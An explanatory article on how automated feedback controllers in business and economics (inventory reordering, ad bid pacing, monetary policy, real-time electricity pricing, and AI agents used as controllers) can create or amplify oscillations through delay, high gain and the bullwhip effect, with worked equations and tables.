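# How automated feedback controllers destabilize the economic systems they manage

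## Feedback, delay and the three ways correction can go wrong

A feedback controller is a rule or program that measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat is a household example. Businesses run many controllers under other names, such as software that reorders goods when stock runs low or raises an advertiser's bids when a campaign has underspent. Under certain conditions, a controller meant to hold a quantity steady instead creates swings or enlarges existing ones. This can happen even when every part works as designed. Economists began borrowing engineers' analysis of the problem in the 1950s. The problem matters again because firms are considering AI agents for the same jobs. These agents are programs, usually with a large language model inside, that observe a situation and make decisions without a person approving each one.

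### A shower with a slow pipe

The usual illustration, which American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) also uses, is a shower whose hot water arrives late. Suppose the bather's target is 38°C, the water comes out at 28°C, and the bather adjusts the valve every ten seconds. The gain is how strongly the bather reacts to a given gap. With a gain of 1, a gap of ten degrees prompts a turn worth ten degrees, and with a gain of 0.5, a turn worth five. If the water took five seconds to travel from the valve to the shower head, a gain of 1 would be ideal because one turn would close the gap.

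Lengthening the pipe so that the water takes fifteen seconds to reach the bather adds delay, the time between a change in the system and the controller's response taking effect. Ten seconds after first turning the valve, the bather still feels water at 28°C, although the valve is already set to 38°C, and so turns it up by another ten degrees. Here is what the bather feels from then on at three different gains.

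| Seconds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5 | 28 | 28 | 33 | 38 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 39.3 | 38 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Gain 1 | 28 | 28 | 38 | 48 | 48 | 38 | 28 | 28 | 38 | 48 |
| Gain 1.2 | 28 | 28 | 40 | 52 | 49.6 | 32.8 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 48.1 | 63.5 |

With a gain of 0.5, the water runs a little too hot and then settles. Engineers call such a system stable because it returns to its resting point after a disturbance. With a gain of 1, the temperature cycles between 28 and 48 once a minute and never settles. Its average is exactly 38, but nobody would count such a shower as a success, as American Scientist notes. With a gain of 1.2, the system is unstable. Each swing is wider than the one before, until the valve reaches its stops and the water alternates between its hottest and coldest.

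Nothing outside the shower disturbed it after the start, and the bather always turned the valve toward hot when the water felt cold and toward cold when it felt hot. The bather could have prevented the trouble by reacting less strongly, or by remembering the turns already made and allowing for the water still in the pipe.

### Controllers in ordinary business

Reordering stock is the same task. A shop compares the goods it has with the goods it wants and orders the difference. Under the widely used order-up-to rule, it also counts goods already on order as part of its stock. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) lists this task with more than a dozen others that have the same structure, including hiring, cash management, hog farming and adjusting a shower's temperature. Each has a stock that somebody wants to keep near a target, and a supply line of things ordered but not yet received.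 The supply line is vacancies and trainees for a firm that is hiring, and the water in the pipes for someone taking a shower. Sterman notes that most of these systems tend to oscillate.

Online advertising platforms use a feedback controller called "pacing" software, which adjusts a campaign's bids in ad auctions to spend the advertiser's daily budget on schedule. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes the usual design. At each update, the software calculates an error, which is 1 minus actual spending divided by target spending. It multiplies the error by a gain and scales the bid by the exponential of the result. If a campaign has spent $80 when it should have spent $100, the error is 0.2. With a gain of 0.5, the software multiplies the bid by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5 percent.

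Many such programs add two more terms, each with its own gain. One responds to the error accumulated so far and the other to how fast the error is changing. American Scientist explains the reason with a car's cruise control. A controller that reacts only to the present gap can settle slightly below the chosen speed. The accumulated-error term removes that offset but tends to cause overshooting, which the rate-of-change term damps. Engineers call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. *Media Trading with Censored Auction Prices* (2026) uses a PID rule as its benchmark for everyday practice in buying ads. The rule measures only the unspent budget, not the market price of the ads or the success of the campaign.

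The same problem of delay arises when an advertiser pays by the click. People click some time after an ad appears, and the record of the click takes longer still to reach the pacing software. The software therefore underestimates spending and keeps raising the bid until the clicks are recorded. Chen warns that this can lead to oscillation or overspending, and suggests smaller gains, longer intervals between updates, or an estimate of the spending still to be recorded from ads already shown.

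Transaction fees and risk limits follow the same pattern. Some cryptocurrency networks measure how full their recent blocks of transactions were, then raise or lower the fee to bring fullness closer to a target. An investment fund with a risk limit estimates how sharply the prices of its holdings have been fluctuating and sells some of them when the estimate exceeds the limit. Because the estimate averages over past days or weeks, the fund may be reacting to market conditions that have already changed.

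Unlike the shower, economic controllers work through other people. If a shop's software cuts prices by 1 percent for every 2 percent by which sales fall short of target, a 10 percent shortfall brings a 5 percent price cut. The effect of that cut depends on elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity that follows a one percent change in its price or reward. If the elasticity is 2 (ignoring the minus sign), sales rise by 10 percent and the gap closes. If it is 3, they rise by 15 percent and overshoot. The software is the same in both cases, but the loop gain is different. Loop gain is the combined strength of all the reactions around the feedback loop, including those of customers, and here it is 0.5 times 2 in the first case and 0.5 times 3 in the second. Chen describes the same effect in ad auctions, where a small increase in a bid does almost nothing while most rivals are bidding more,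 but an equal increase raises spending sharply once the bid reaches the level where rivals cluster. Gains that engineers tuned in one market can make bids oscillate in another.

### When an AI agent replaces the rule

An engineer can open a file and read a pacing program's gain, but an AI agent has no such number. When a language model is instructed to keep stock near a target, an observer can learn how strongly it reacts to a shortage only by watching it act, and that strength may differ from one run to the next.

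Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put AI agents in charge of a simulated four-firm supply chain for 25 weeks and repeated the simulation thirty times under identical conditions. With the steadiest of the three models they compared, total cost averaged 1,585 but reached 2,847 in the worst run. With the least steady, the standard deviation of cost was 52 percent of the mean. The researchers did not measure gain itself, but they attributed the problem to systematic errors such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting goods already on the way. These errors amount to setting the gain too high and failing to account for the delivery delay.

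An agent may also rewrite its own rule. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank controllers by what they can change while running. Controllers at the lowest level follow a fixed rule. Those at successively higher levels adjust their own gains, choose among several strategies, rearrange their own components, and revise the goal. In one of their simulations, a program switches between two control rules, each stable on its own. The system became unstable once the average time between switches fell below about 1.2 seconds. Delay worsened the instability, and agents add a lot of delay because they spend time reasoning and waiting for outside tools, in addition to the time it takes to measure and act.

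### Three failures that look alike

At least three different mechanisms can cause a system to swing too much. The swings look the same on a chart, but a fix for one mechanism may do nothing for another.

The shower is an example of overshoot in a single loop. This can happen with only one controller, when the gain is too high for the delay. The main sign is repeated swings after a single disturbance.

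Amplification along a supply chain, in which a disturbance leaves a stage larger than it entered, can occur without any oscillation. Sterman simulates a manufacturer that sells 10,000 units a week when orders suddenly and permanently rise by 20 percent. Production takes eight weeks, so the firm's inventory falls at first. To refill it, and to build the larger inventory that higher sales require, the firm has to make more than it sells for a while. Production starts peak about four weeks after the jump, at more than 42 percent above the old level, and then fall smoothly to the new level. The firm's suppliers therefore receive a surge of more than 42 percent when customer orders rose by only 20 percent, and each supplier enlarges it again for the same reasons. Sterman concludes that, with such delays, even skilled managers can't avoid amplification, though they can avoid oscillation. This conclusion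 applies to a lasting jump in demand. A firm has more freedom when demand varies randomly, because it can let its inventory absorb some of the variation.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) called the supply-chain form of this the bullwhip effect. Orders vary more than the sales that prompted them, and the distortion grows with each step away from the customer.

The remaining mechanism is several controllers responding to the same signal at once. In the shower example, this would happen if ten bathers each had a handle on one shared valve. Each bather has a gain of only 0.12 and, alone, would bring the water slowly and safely to 38°C. But they all feel the same cold water and turn their handles at the same moment, so their combined gain is 1.2 and the temperature swings grow without limit. Testing the bathers one at a time would not reveal the problem. This mechanism also involves no chain,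 since no bather passes a disturbance to another. The economic counterpart is a set of funds with similar risk limits selling the same shares on the same day. Shared design makes such coincidence more likely, and Chen reports that advertising platforms commonly give all their campaigns the same gains.

Controllers can also interfere with each other when their targets differ. Chen discusses software in which one controller keeps an ad campaign's spending on schedule and another holds down the cost per click, both by adjusting the same bid. A correction by either can push the other further from its target. Eslami and Yu conclude that when several agents each govern part of one system, in general no agent can check by itself that the whole is stable, because stability depends on how fast the others adapt and how late they act.

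The mechanisms can also combine. In the supply chain that Long and colleagues simulated, differences between identical runs were small at the retailer and much larger at the distributor and the factory. These differences grew from week to week as the delayed effects of early differences appeared.

### Where the ideas came from

Simon (1952), in *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control*, modelled the control of a factory's production rate as a servomechanism, or self-correcting machine, to study when it is stable and which decision rule costs least. In 1954 A. W. Phillips, who had demonstrated a hydraulic model of the economy at the London School of Economics five years earlier, applied PID control to stabilizing a whole economy. Jay Forrester of MIT used computer simulation to study firms and their suppliers, first in the 1958 article *Industrial Dynamics*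 and then in a 1961 book of the same name. He argued that normal manufacturing and distribution practices can generate the disturbances that managers blame on outside events. In macroeconomics the approach lost influence after 1976, when Robert Lucas objected that people change their behaviour once they know the rule a government follows. In control terms, changing the controller also changes the loop gain, so a model based on people's old behaviour is misleading.

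### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can be used to calculate exactly when any system that meets its assumptions stops settling and starts oscillating. It is hard to know whether a real system meets those assumptions. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the quantities in their stability condition may be hard to determine for a language model. Their condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

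Experiments are better at finding causes. A researcher can hold customer demand fixed, so that any additional swings must come from the players, and remove sensible reasons for over-ordering, such as expected price rises or rationing by suppliers. Sterman reports that instability and hoarding appear even then. But an experiment's findings describe only the players who took part, and findings about AI players quickly become outdated. When Long and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with its successor, GPT-5 mini, the cost of running the chain fell by 70 percent.

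Only records from real markets and firms can show how large these effects are in practice, and the results depend on how the effects are measured. According to Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, the bullwhip effect looks almost inevitable in data on single products but may be absent from the accounts of whole companies over many months. Records are also poor evidence of motive. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, drivers near New York queued for petrol with tanks three-quarters full, and the length of the queue is consistent with either rational behaviour or panic. Sterman points out that limits on purchases should have eased the shortage if drivers were acting rationally, but might have convinced more of them that the shortage was real if they were panicking.

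Simulation can model situations that do not exist yet, such as a market in which AI agents make most of the decisions. It can show that a given set of reactions is enough to produce a crash or a cycle, but not that real agents will react that way. That limitation matters because the outcome can depend on how strong the reaction is, as it did in the shower example, where the strength was either 0.5 or 1.2.

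## Theory: when delay turns one correction into an oscillation

The shower with the slow pipe follows an equation short enough to solve by hand. Let x(t) be the gap between a quantity and its target in period t, and let the controller change the quantity each period in proportion to the gap one period earlier. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

where k is the loop gain. The shower's valve had exactly the effect the bather intended, so k was simply the bather's own gain of 0.5, 1 or 1.2.

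### How strong a late correction can be

We can find the safe values of k by looking for solutions in which the gap changes by the same factor r every period, so that x(t) = r^t. Substituting this into the equation gives r² − r + k = 0, so r = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2.

If k is between 0 and 1/4, both values of r are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the gap shrinks smoothly. Above 1/4, the number under the root is negative, so r becomes a pair of complex numbers and the gap swings back and forth across zero. These two values have the same size and their product is k, so each has size √k, and the swings change by that factor every period. They die out if k is below 1, persist at k = 1 and grow above it. At k = 0 nothing corrects the gap, and a negative k pushes the quantity away from its target, so the rule is stable only for k between 0 and 1. Here is what happens to an initial gap of 100.

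| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 44 | 32 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| k = 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 40 | −20 | −44 | −32 | −6 | 14 | 17 | 9 | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| k = 1.1 | 100 | 100 | −10 | −120 | −109 | 23 | 143 | 118 | −40 | −169 | −125 | 60 | 198 |

At k = 0.6 the quantity first overshoots by 44, but the swings shrink by about 23 percent each period. At k = 1.1 they grow by about 5 percent each period, doubling the gap by period 12.

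A controller that responds to the current gap follows x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t), which is stable for k up to 2 and overshoots only when k exceeds 1. A one-period delay lowers the stability limit from 2 to 1 and the highest gain without overshoot from 1 to 0.25. If the controller responds to a gap m periods old, the stability limit is 2·sin(π/(4m + 2)), which is 0.62 for a two-period delay and 0.15 for a ten-period delay.

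As m grows, the limit multiplied by the delay approaches π/2, or about 1.57. The same bound applies to a controller that acts continuously, changing the quantity at a rate of b times the gap it saw Δ days ago. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, proves that this loop is stable when b times Δ is below π/2. At the limit, the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle. As the quantity rises through its target, the controller is still responding to the bottom of the last trough, so it pushes upward hardest when it should stop.

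Oscillation begins at much shorter delays. The gap can decline smoothly at a rate s only if s·e^(−sΔ) equals b. The left side cannot exceed 1/(eΔ), so smooth decline is impossible once b times Δ passes 1/e, or about 0.37. If a firm corrects its stock at a rate of 10 percent of the gap per day, the stock returns smoothly to target when the delay is under 3.7 days, and with fading swings when the delay is between 3.7 and 15.7 days. With a longer delay, the stock never settles at the target.

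Engineers measure the distance from the limit in two ways. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before swings stop dying out. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of a cycle, at the frequency where a swing returns around the loop at its original size. If the firm's delay is five days, b times Δ is 0.5 and the gain margin is 1.57/0.5, or about 3.1. The loop could also tolerate another 10.7 days of delay, which in the relevant 63-day cycle is a phase margin of about 61 degrees. Customers who become more sensitive reduce the gain margin, and slower information reduces the phase margin. Eslami and Yu warn that an AI agent's reasoning time can also reduce the phase margin.

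### The people being steered are part of the loop

Customers' responses count toward k, as they did for the shop whose software cut prices when sales fell short. At an elasticity of 2, its loop gain was 1, which closed the gap exactly. If sales figures reached the software one period late, the same loop gain would produce swings that never die out. With that delay and an elasticity of 3, the swings would grow by 22 percent each period.

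A market can form such a loop even without a controller. In the cobweb model, farmers decide how much to grow from last season's price, and the crop then sells at whatever price leads buyers to take all of it. A high price leads to a large crop, which brings a low price, which leads to a small crop. For small deviations, each season's price deviation is the previous one multiplied by −(elasticity of supply / elasticity of demand), so the price settles only if farmers respond to it less strongly than buyers do. If the ratio is 0.8, a price 10 percent too high is followed by one 8 percent too low and then one 6.4 percent too high. If the ratio is 1.2, the same 10 percent deviation is followed by deviations of −12, 14.4 and −17.3 percent.

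*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) finds the mirror image in electricity. Under real-time pricing, households and firms pay the wholesale price, which changes every five minutes in most US regions. The grid operator knows what power costs to produce but not how customers will respond to a price. In the model, the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will be the same as in the last, and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed. When the price is high, customers cut back. The operator then expects low demand and sets a low price, and customers increase their use again.

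In the electricity market the price lags behind demand, whereas in the cobweb model supply lags behind the price, so the stability condition is reversed. The electricity market is stable if customers' elasticity is below producers' at every price. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one example, customers' elasticity reaches twice producers' and the market still settles, because part of demand doesn't depend on price.

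Volatility can grow well before the market reaches the limit. For a stable market subject to continual small disturbances, Roozbehani and colleagues derive a ceiling on volatility proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest value of the elasticity ratio. The ceiling is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5. Because a ceiling doesn't predict actual volatility, they also simulated a day of trading. Real-time pricing multiplied volatility by 51 under one set of costs and preferences and by 2.3 under another. Forecasting demand from several past intervals did little to help. Once the ratio passed about 1.05, no forecast of this kind stabilized the simulated market from every starting point.

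Grid planners want batteries and smart appliances because they make customers more responsive, but in this model they also make the market less stable. The model omits limits on generating capacity and power lines, and it treats supply as certain. Roozbehani and colleagues accept that responsive customers may be worth having when supply fluctuates. They also find little danger when only a small share of customers face real-time prices.

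### When doing nothing is better

In the runs so far, nothing disturbed the system after the start. A government trying to steady an economy faces new disturbances all the time, and its policy adds fluctuations of its own. In 1953 Milton Friedman worked out when the total gets smaller. Let s_x be the standard deviation of national income without the policy, s_y the standard deviation of the policy's effects on income, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of their sum is

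s_x² + s_y² + 2·r·s_x·s_y

This is smaller than s_x² only if r is below −s_y/(2·s_x). A policy whose effects are as large as the disturbance therefore reduces the variance only if its correlation with the disturbance is below −0.5. For a policy with effects half as large, the correlation must be below −0.25. The table gives the remaining variance as a percentage of the variance without policy.

| Correlation with the disturbance | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
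|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as large as the disturbance | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Policy half as large | 125 | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |

A policy that pushes in the right direction slightly more often than not can thus make matters worse. The best size for a policy is −r times the size of the disturbance, so a poorly timed policy should be weak.

Friedman's condition also limits how late a policy can be and still help. If the disturbance is a regular wave and the policy is its mirror image but arrives late, the correlation between them is minus the cosine of the lag. A full-sized policy then helps only if it is less than a sixth of a cycle late, and a half-sized one only if it is less than about a fifth of a cycle late. In a five-year business cycle, those limits are ten months and nearly thirteen months.

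Friedman thought the lags in monetary policy were too long and variable for a central bank to correct disturbances reliably. Bordo and Schwartz (1983) summarize his reasoning in *The Importance of Stable Money*. An "inside lag" passes before the central bank responds to a disturbance, and an "outside lag" passes before the change in money affects the economy. He proposed that the money supply grow at a fixed rate regardless of economic conditions, which in control terms means a feedback gain of zero.

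Bordo and Schwartz favoured Friedman's rule, but the evidence they collected is mixed. Most studies of the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s concluded that the Federal Reserve's judgement had done better than fixed money growth of 3 or 4 percent would have. A study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s found that a fixed rule would have made growth considerably steadier. Another, which used Friedman's own method, found US policy destabilizing for much of the postwar period. Each comparison depends on a model of what would have happened under a different policy.

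### What Phillips found

Phillips wanted to know which kinds of correction work despite lags. As *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) recounts, he tried PID rules on a model economy in 1954 and 1957. He found that the three terms have the same strengths and weaknesses in the model as in a car's cruise control.

A simpler calculation than his shows why proportional correction alone leaves part of a slump in place. Suppose demand falls permanently by 10 and the government spends, each quarter, P times the previous quarter's shortfall. With P = 0.5, the shortfall runs 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settles at about 6.7. It can't settle at zero, because spending would then stop and the shortfall would return. In general it settles at 10/(1 + P), but if P is raised to 1, the shortfall alternates between 10 and 0 forever. This policy can therefore permanently remove only less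 than half of the slump while remaining stable.

Under an integral rule, the government keeps raising its spending as long as any shortfall remains. The equation at the start of this section describes such a rule, since each correction adds to the earlier ones. The rule removes the gap completely, but oscillates once k exceeds 1/4.

A derivative term reacts to the change in the gap, but its information is just as late. Under the k = 0.6 rule, swings keep 77 percent of their size each period. Adding a derivative term with a gain of 0.1 on the change between the last two gaps the controller has seen lowers that to 74 percent, but a gain of 0.6 raises it to 98 percent. Phillips showed in his 1957 article that the shape of a lag matters as well as its length. A policy that works when effects build up gradually may cause growing cycles when they all arrive at once after a wait.

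Central banks later adopted a simpler formula, the Taylor rule, as a benchmark. John Taylor proposed the rule in 1993. It sets the interest rate in proportion to inflation and to the gap between actual and normal output. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* classifies it as a proportional rule.

### Calmer at one speed, rougher at another

Any record of ups and downs is a sum of waves, some slow and some fast, and its variance is the sum of their contributions. A controller can shrink some of these waves and enlarge others. *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy* (Brock and Durlauf, 2004) brought into economics a constraint that goes back to the engineer Hendrik Bode in the 1930s. For each frequency, let S be the size of the waves with the controller divided by their size without it. If the system doesn't explode without the controller, the logarithm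 of S averages zero over all frequencies, whatever the controller does. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down in one place raises the surface elsewhere. A controller that halves the waves in the slowest quarter of the frequency range must enlarge the others by an average of at least 26 percent. If the system would explode without the controller, the average logarithm is above zero, so the same reduction requires enlarging the other waves even more.

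The delayed rule from the start of this section also satisfies the constraint. With k = 0.6, swings lasting 36 periods shrink to 30 percent of their uncontrolled size, but swings lasting about seven periods grow to 2.7 times theirs. With k = 0.2, the slow swings shrink only to 76 percent and the faster ones grow to 1.3 times. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile, because economic data usually contain more slow variation than fast, so the total variance can fall a good deal even while some cycles get worse.

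*Design Limits and Dynamic Policy Analysis* (Brock, Durlauf and Rondina, 2008) applied the idea to interest rates. It compared Taylor's original rule with a more aggressive version and with the best rule of similar form for each of two models of the economy. Households and firms respond only to the past in the backward-looking model, but also act on their expectations in the forward-looking one.

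| Variance of inflation / output | Taylor's rule | More aggressive rule | Best rule for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking model | 12.2 / 5.7 | 3.5 / 9.7 | 5.1 / 5.7 |
| Forward-looking model | 3.1 / 9.4 | 3.1 / 5.9 | 3.5 / 0.8 |

In the backward-looking model, the best rule more than halves the variance of inflation without making output more variable. Both alternatives to Taylor's rule make inflation less variable over cycles of eight years or more but more variable over cycles of two to four years, and the more aggressive rule increases this short-cycle variability more. A central bank that looked only at total variance would miss the increase, and whether it matters depends on how much harm short cycles do.

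The constraint changes when people's expectations affect the present. Brock and colleagues prove that a rule can then sometimes reduce variance at every frequency at once. People who know how the central bank will react adjust in advance, which does some of the stabilizing the bank would otherwise have to do. The result holds only if people know the rule and forecast correctly from it.

A central bank can't be sure which of these models is closer to the truth. SUERF's *Monetary policy rules* (2023), a brief on choosing a policy under that uncertainty, concludes that policymakers should react much less strongly than the average of the rules that suit each model individually. Engineers similarly leave a gain margin in case they have misjudged the loop.

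### Caps, learning and foresight

All these results come from linear equations, in which twice the gap always brings twice the correction. The swings in an unstable linear system grow without limit, but real controllers can only correct so much. If every correction in the k = 1.1 run from the first table is capped at 50, the gap falls from 100 to 50, 0 and −50, then repeats the sequence −50, 0, 50, 50, 0, −50 forever. The cap stops the swings from growing but doesn't end them. Itkin proves a related result for a regulator whose chance of punishing rule-breakers rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off. Just beyond the critical delay, the share of rule-breakers swings within bounds, and the swings widen gradually as the delay grows.

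Limits can also cause overshoot. American Scientist gives the example of a car that can't hold 60 on a steep climb. Its cruise control accumulates error all the way up and may then drive the car at 80 down the other side.

People and programs may also learn from a controller's behaviour, which changes k over time. Itkin simulated 240 agents that gained by breaking a rule but risked punishment from a regulator acting on old information. Agents that broke the rule whenever the regulator seemed relaxed were stable in every run without delay, but 96 percent of runs developed large swings once the delay reached eight steps. Agents that learned from their past rewards and punishments did better, with large swings in 66 percent of runs at a delay of twenty steps. But only about 42 percent of their runs were stable without delay, so learning itself had introduced instability. Agents whose behaviour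 never changed produced no large swings at any delay, because they left the regulator's feedback loop open. Itkin calls the mathematical version of the model "a caricature, not a forecast", and the percentages apply only to these simulated agents.

Foresight among the people a controller steers can weaken the controller as well as help it. Bordo and Schwartz describe a 1975 model by Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace in which people learn the central bank's rule and build it into their price and wage decisions. Only surprises then affect output, so a predictable policy has zero gain in the part of the loop that runs through output.

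A controller can cancel its own delay by adding its last correction, whose effect hasn't yet been measured, to the old gap before choosing the next one. If nothing else has disturbed the system, the sum is exactly the current gap, and the rule is again stable up to k = 2. An order-up-to rule makes the same allowance when it counts goods on order as stock. The calculation works only with an accurate estimate of how strongly people will respond. A controller that tries to close the whole gap at once succeeds if the estimate is right, but if people respond twice as strongly as estimated, it causes a swing that never dies out.

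## Theory: how order swings grow along a supply chain

The order-up-to rule avoids the overshoot described in the previous section, but a firm's orders under it can still vary far more than its sales. Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect* that executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing this with nappies. Consumers bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated more.

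### A target that moves

At the end of each week, a shop using the rule adds up its stock and the goods on order, subtracts unfilled orders, and orders enough to bring the total up to a target. If the target never changes, each order simply replaces the week's sales. In practice the target usually depends on a forecast. A shop that wants enough goods for L weeks sets its target at L times forecast weekly sales, which gives

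order = this week's sales + L × (change in the forecast)

Here L is the delivery time plus one week, because the shop has to wait a week before it can order again. If delivery takes two weeks, L is 3. Suppose the shop forecasts sales by averaging the last five weeks. It normally sells 100 units a week, but sells 110 in week 1.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
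| Sales | 100 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast | 100 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 100 | 100 |
| Target | 300 | 306 | 306 | 306 | 306 | 306 | 300 | 300 |
| Order | 100 | 116 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |

Sales rose by 10 and the order rose by 16. The shop replaced the 10 extra units it had sold and bought 6 more because its target had gone up. Five weeks later the busy week dropped out of the average, the target fell, and the shop ordered 6 units fewer than it sold. If sales had stayed at 110, the shop would have ordered 116 for five weeks and then 110.

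### How much the orders vary

Each week's sales therefore affect orders twice, first multiplied by 1 + L/p and then, p weeks later, by −L/p, where p is the number of weeks in the average. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variances of the two effects add up. The bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of the demand it receives, is then

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

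With L = 3 and p = 5, this is 1.6² + 0.6², or 2.92. Chen and colleagues published this analysis in 2000 in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*. The formula is a lower bound because many firms also hold safety stock and adjust it as their estimate of demand variability changes. Simchi-Levi's lecture *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* shows that this adjustment adds at least z²L/p² to the ratio when demand follows a normal distribution, where z sets how much safety stock the firm holds. With z = 2, the ratio in the example is at least 3.40.

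In the basic formula, the bullwhip ratio depends only on L/p. If the shop averages demand over ten weeks instead of five, the ratio falls from 2.92 to 1.78. If L doubles to 6 and the shop keeps its five-week average, the ratio rises to 6.28. A firm with slow suppliers can keep its orders steady by averaging over a longer period, but it will then be slower to notice a real change in demand.

The ratio also depends on the forecasting method. Exponential smoothing, a common alternative, weights recent weeks more heavily than older ones. Chen and colleagues find that it always produces a higher ratio than a moving average of equal accuracy. In this example, the ratio is 4.2. Forecasting a trend as well as a level raises the ratio further, even if sales have no trend, because the firm must estimate one more quantity from the same noisy data.

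### Four firms in a row

Suppose the shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory, which places production orders. All four use the same rule with L = 3 and p = 5. In one version of the chain, every firm forecasts from the shop's sales, and in the other, each firm forecasts only from the orders it receives. The table gives the variance of each firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

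| | Shop | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All see customer sales | 2.9 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 17.3 |
| Each sees only incoming orders, lower bound | 2.9 | 8.5 | 24.9 | 72.7 |
| Each sees only incoming orders, exact value | 2.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 172 |

Sharing sales data reduces amplification but doesn't end it. When the forecast rises by 2 units, each of the four firms raises its target by 6. The factory's order therefore rises by 34, to cover all four increases and the 10 extra units sold. In the formula, each firm's L is replaced by the sum of the L values up to and including that firm, which is 12 for the factory.

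Without shared data, each firm treats the previous firm's target adjustment as customer demand, so the effects multiply. Chen and colleagues give the product of the four ratios, 2.92⁴, as a lower bound. The exact value is higher because the orders a firm receives are not independent from week to week. A low order tends to follow a high one five weeks later, and a five-week average amplifies this pattern particularly strongly. If orders pass up the chain without delay, a single week in which the shop sells 10 extra units raises the factory's order from 100 units to 166, and five weeks later the factory orders only 2.

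A slightly larger rise in sales would make that second order negative. The formulas allow negative orders, on the assumption that firms can return goods at no cost. Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in their simulations. It is less plausible at the top of a long chain, where orders in this example have a standard deviation 13 times that of customer demand. Real orders can't fall below zero, so the swings would be smaller than the formula implies.

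Order swings can be very large even when orders cannot be negative. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, simulated a four-stage semiconductor supply chain with this limit. The variance of orders at the top averaged 427 times that of customer demand, and the foundry stage alone multiplied the variance by about ten. But under the order-up-to rule, the severity of the effect differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand and actual semiconductor sales figures. Calculations for one demand pattern may therefore be a poor guide to another.

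### When every firm is doing its best

In the example so far, the shop reacts to a random fluctuation as if it carried information. If the shop knew that its weekly sales were independent, with an average of 100, it would keep its target fixed. But Lee and colleagues argue that better managers wouldn't end the bullwhip effect, because a firm can have good reasons to let its orders swing more than its sales.

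A firm's best policy is to keep a fixed inventory target when four conditions hold, and its orders then vary exactly as much as demand. The conditions are that the firm has no reason to use past demand to forecast future demand, its supplier can always deliver any quantity after a fixed lead time, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the purchase price never changes. If any one of these conditions fails, a cost-minimizing firm has a reason to let its orders vary more than its sales.

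The first cause of amplification is forecasting. In many markets, high sales this week make high sales next week more likely. Lee and colleagues model this with a correlation ρ between demand in one period and demand in the next. They prove that when ρ is positive, a retailer's orders vary more than demand even if it forecasts correctly and minimizes its expected costs. The next table compares their result for a two-week delivery time with the ratio that Chen and colleagues derive for a five-week moving average.

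| Correlation between successive weeks | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-week moving average | 2.98 | 2.92 | 2.86 |
| Best possible forecast | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.64 |

When sales tend to persist, nearly all the amplification remains even with the best forecast, because a busy week is likely to be followed by more busy weeks and the retailer needs more stock. When high and low weeks tend to alternate, the best forecast makes orders steadier than sales, so the amplification under the moving average comes entirely from using the wrong forecasting method.

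Shortages give firms a different reason to over-order. Suppose ten shops each need 100 units, but the manufacturer has only 800 and divides them in proportion to orders. If all the shops order what they need, each gets 80. A shop that orders 125 while the others order 100 gets about 98. If all ten order 125, each gets 80 again, and the manufacturer sees orders for 1,250 units when the shops need 1,000. Lee and colleagues prove that retailers who anticipate one another's orders will inflate their own whenever a shortage is possible. They do so only when demand is high, so the peaks in orders grow while the troughs stay the same.

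Shortages can also lengthen delivery times. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Nielsen and Nielsen, 2014) describes semiconductor lead times that range from several weeks when demand is low to several months when it is high. If a shop sells 100 units a week and raises its estimate of L from 3 to 3.3 weeks, it will order 30 extra units even if its sales haven't changed. If many customers do this, their extra orders can lengthen the supplier's queue and justify raising the estimate again. The chain then contains a feedback loop, which the earlier formulas rule out by assuming fixed lead times.

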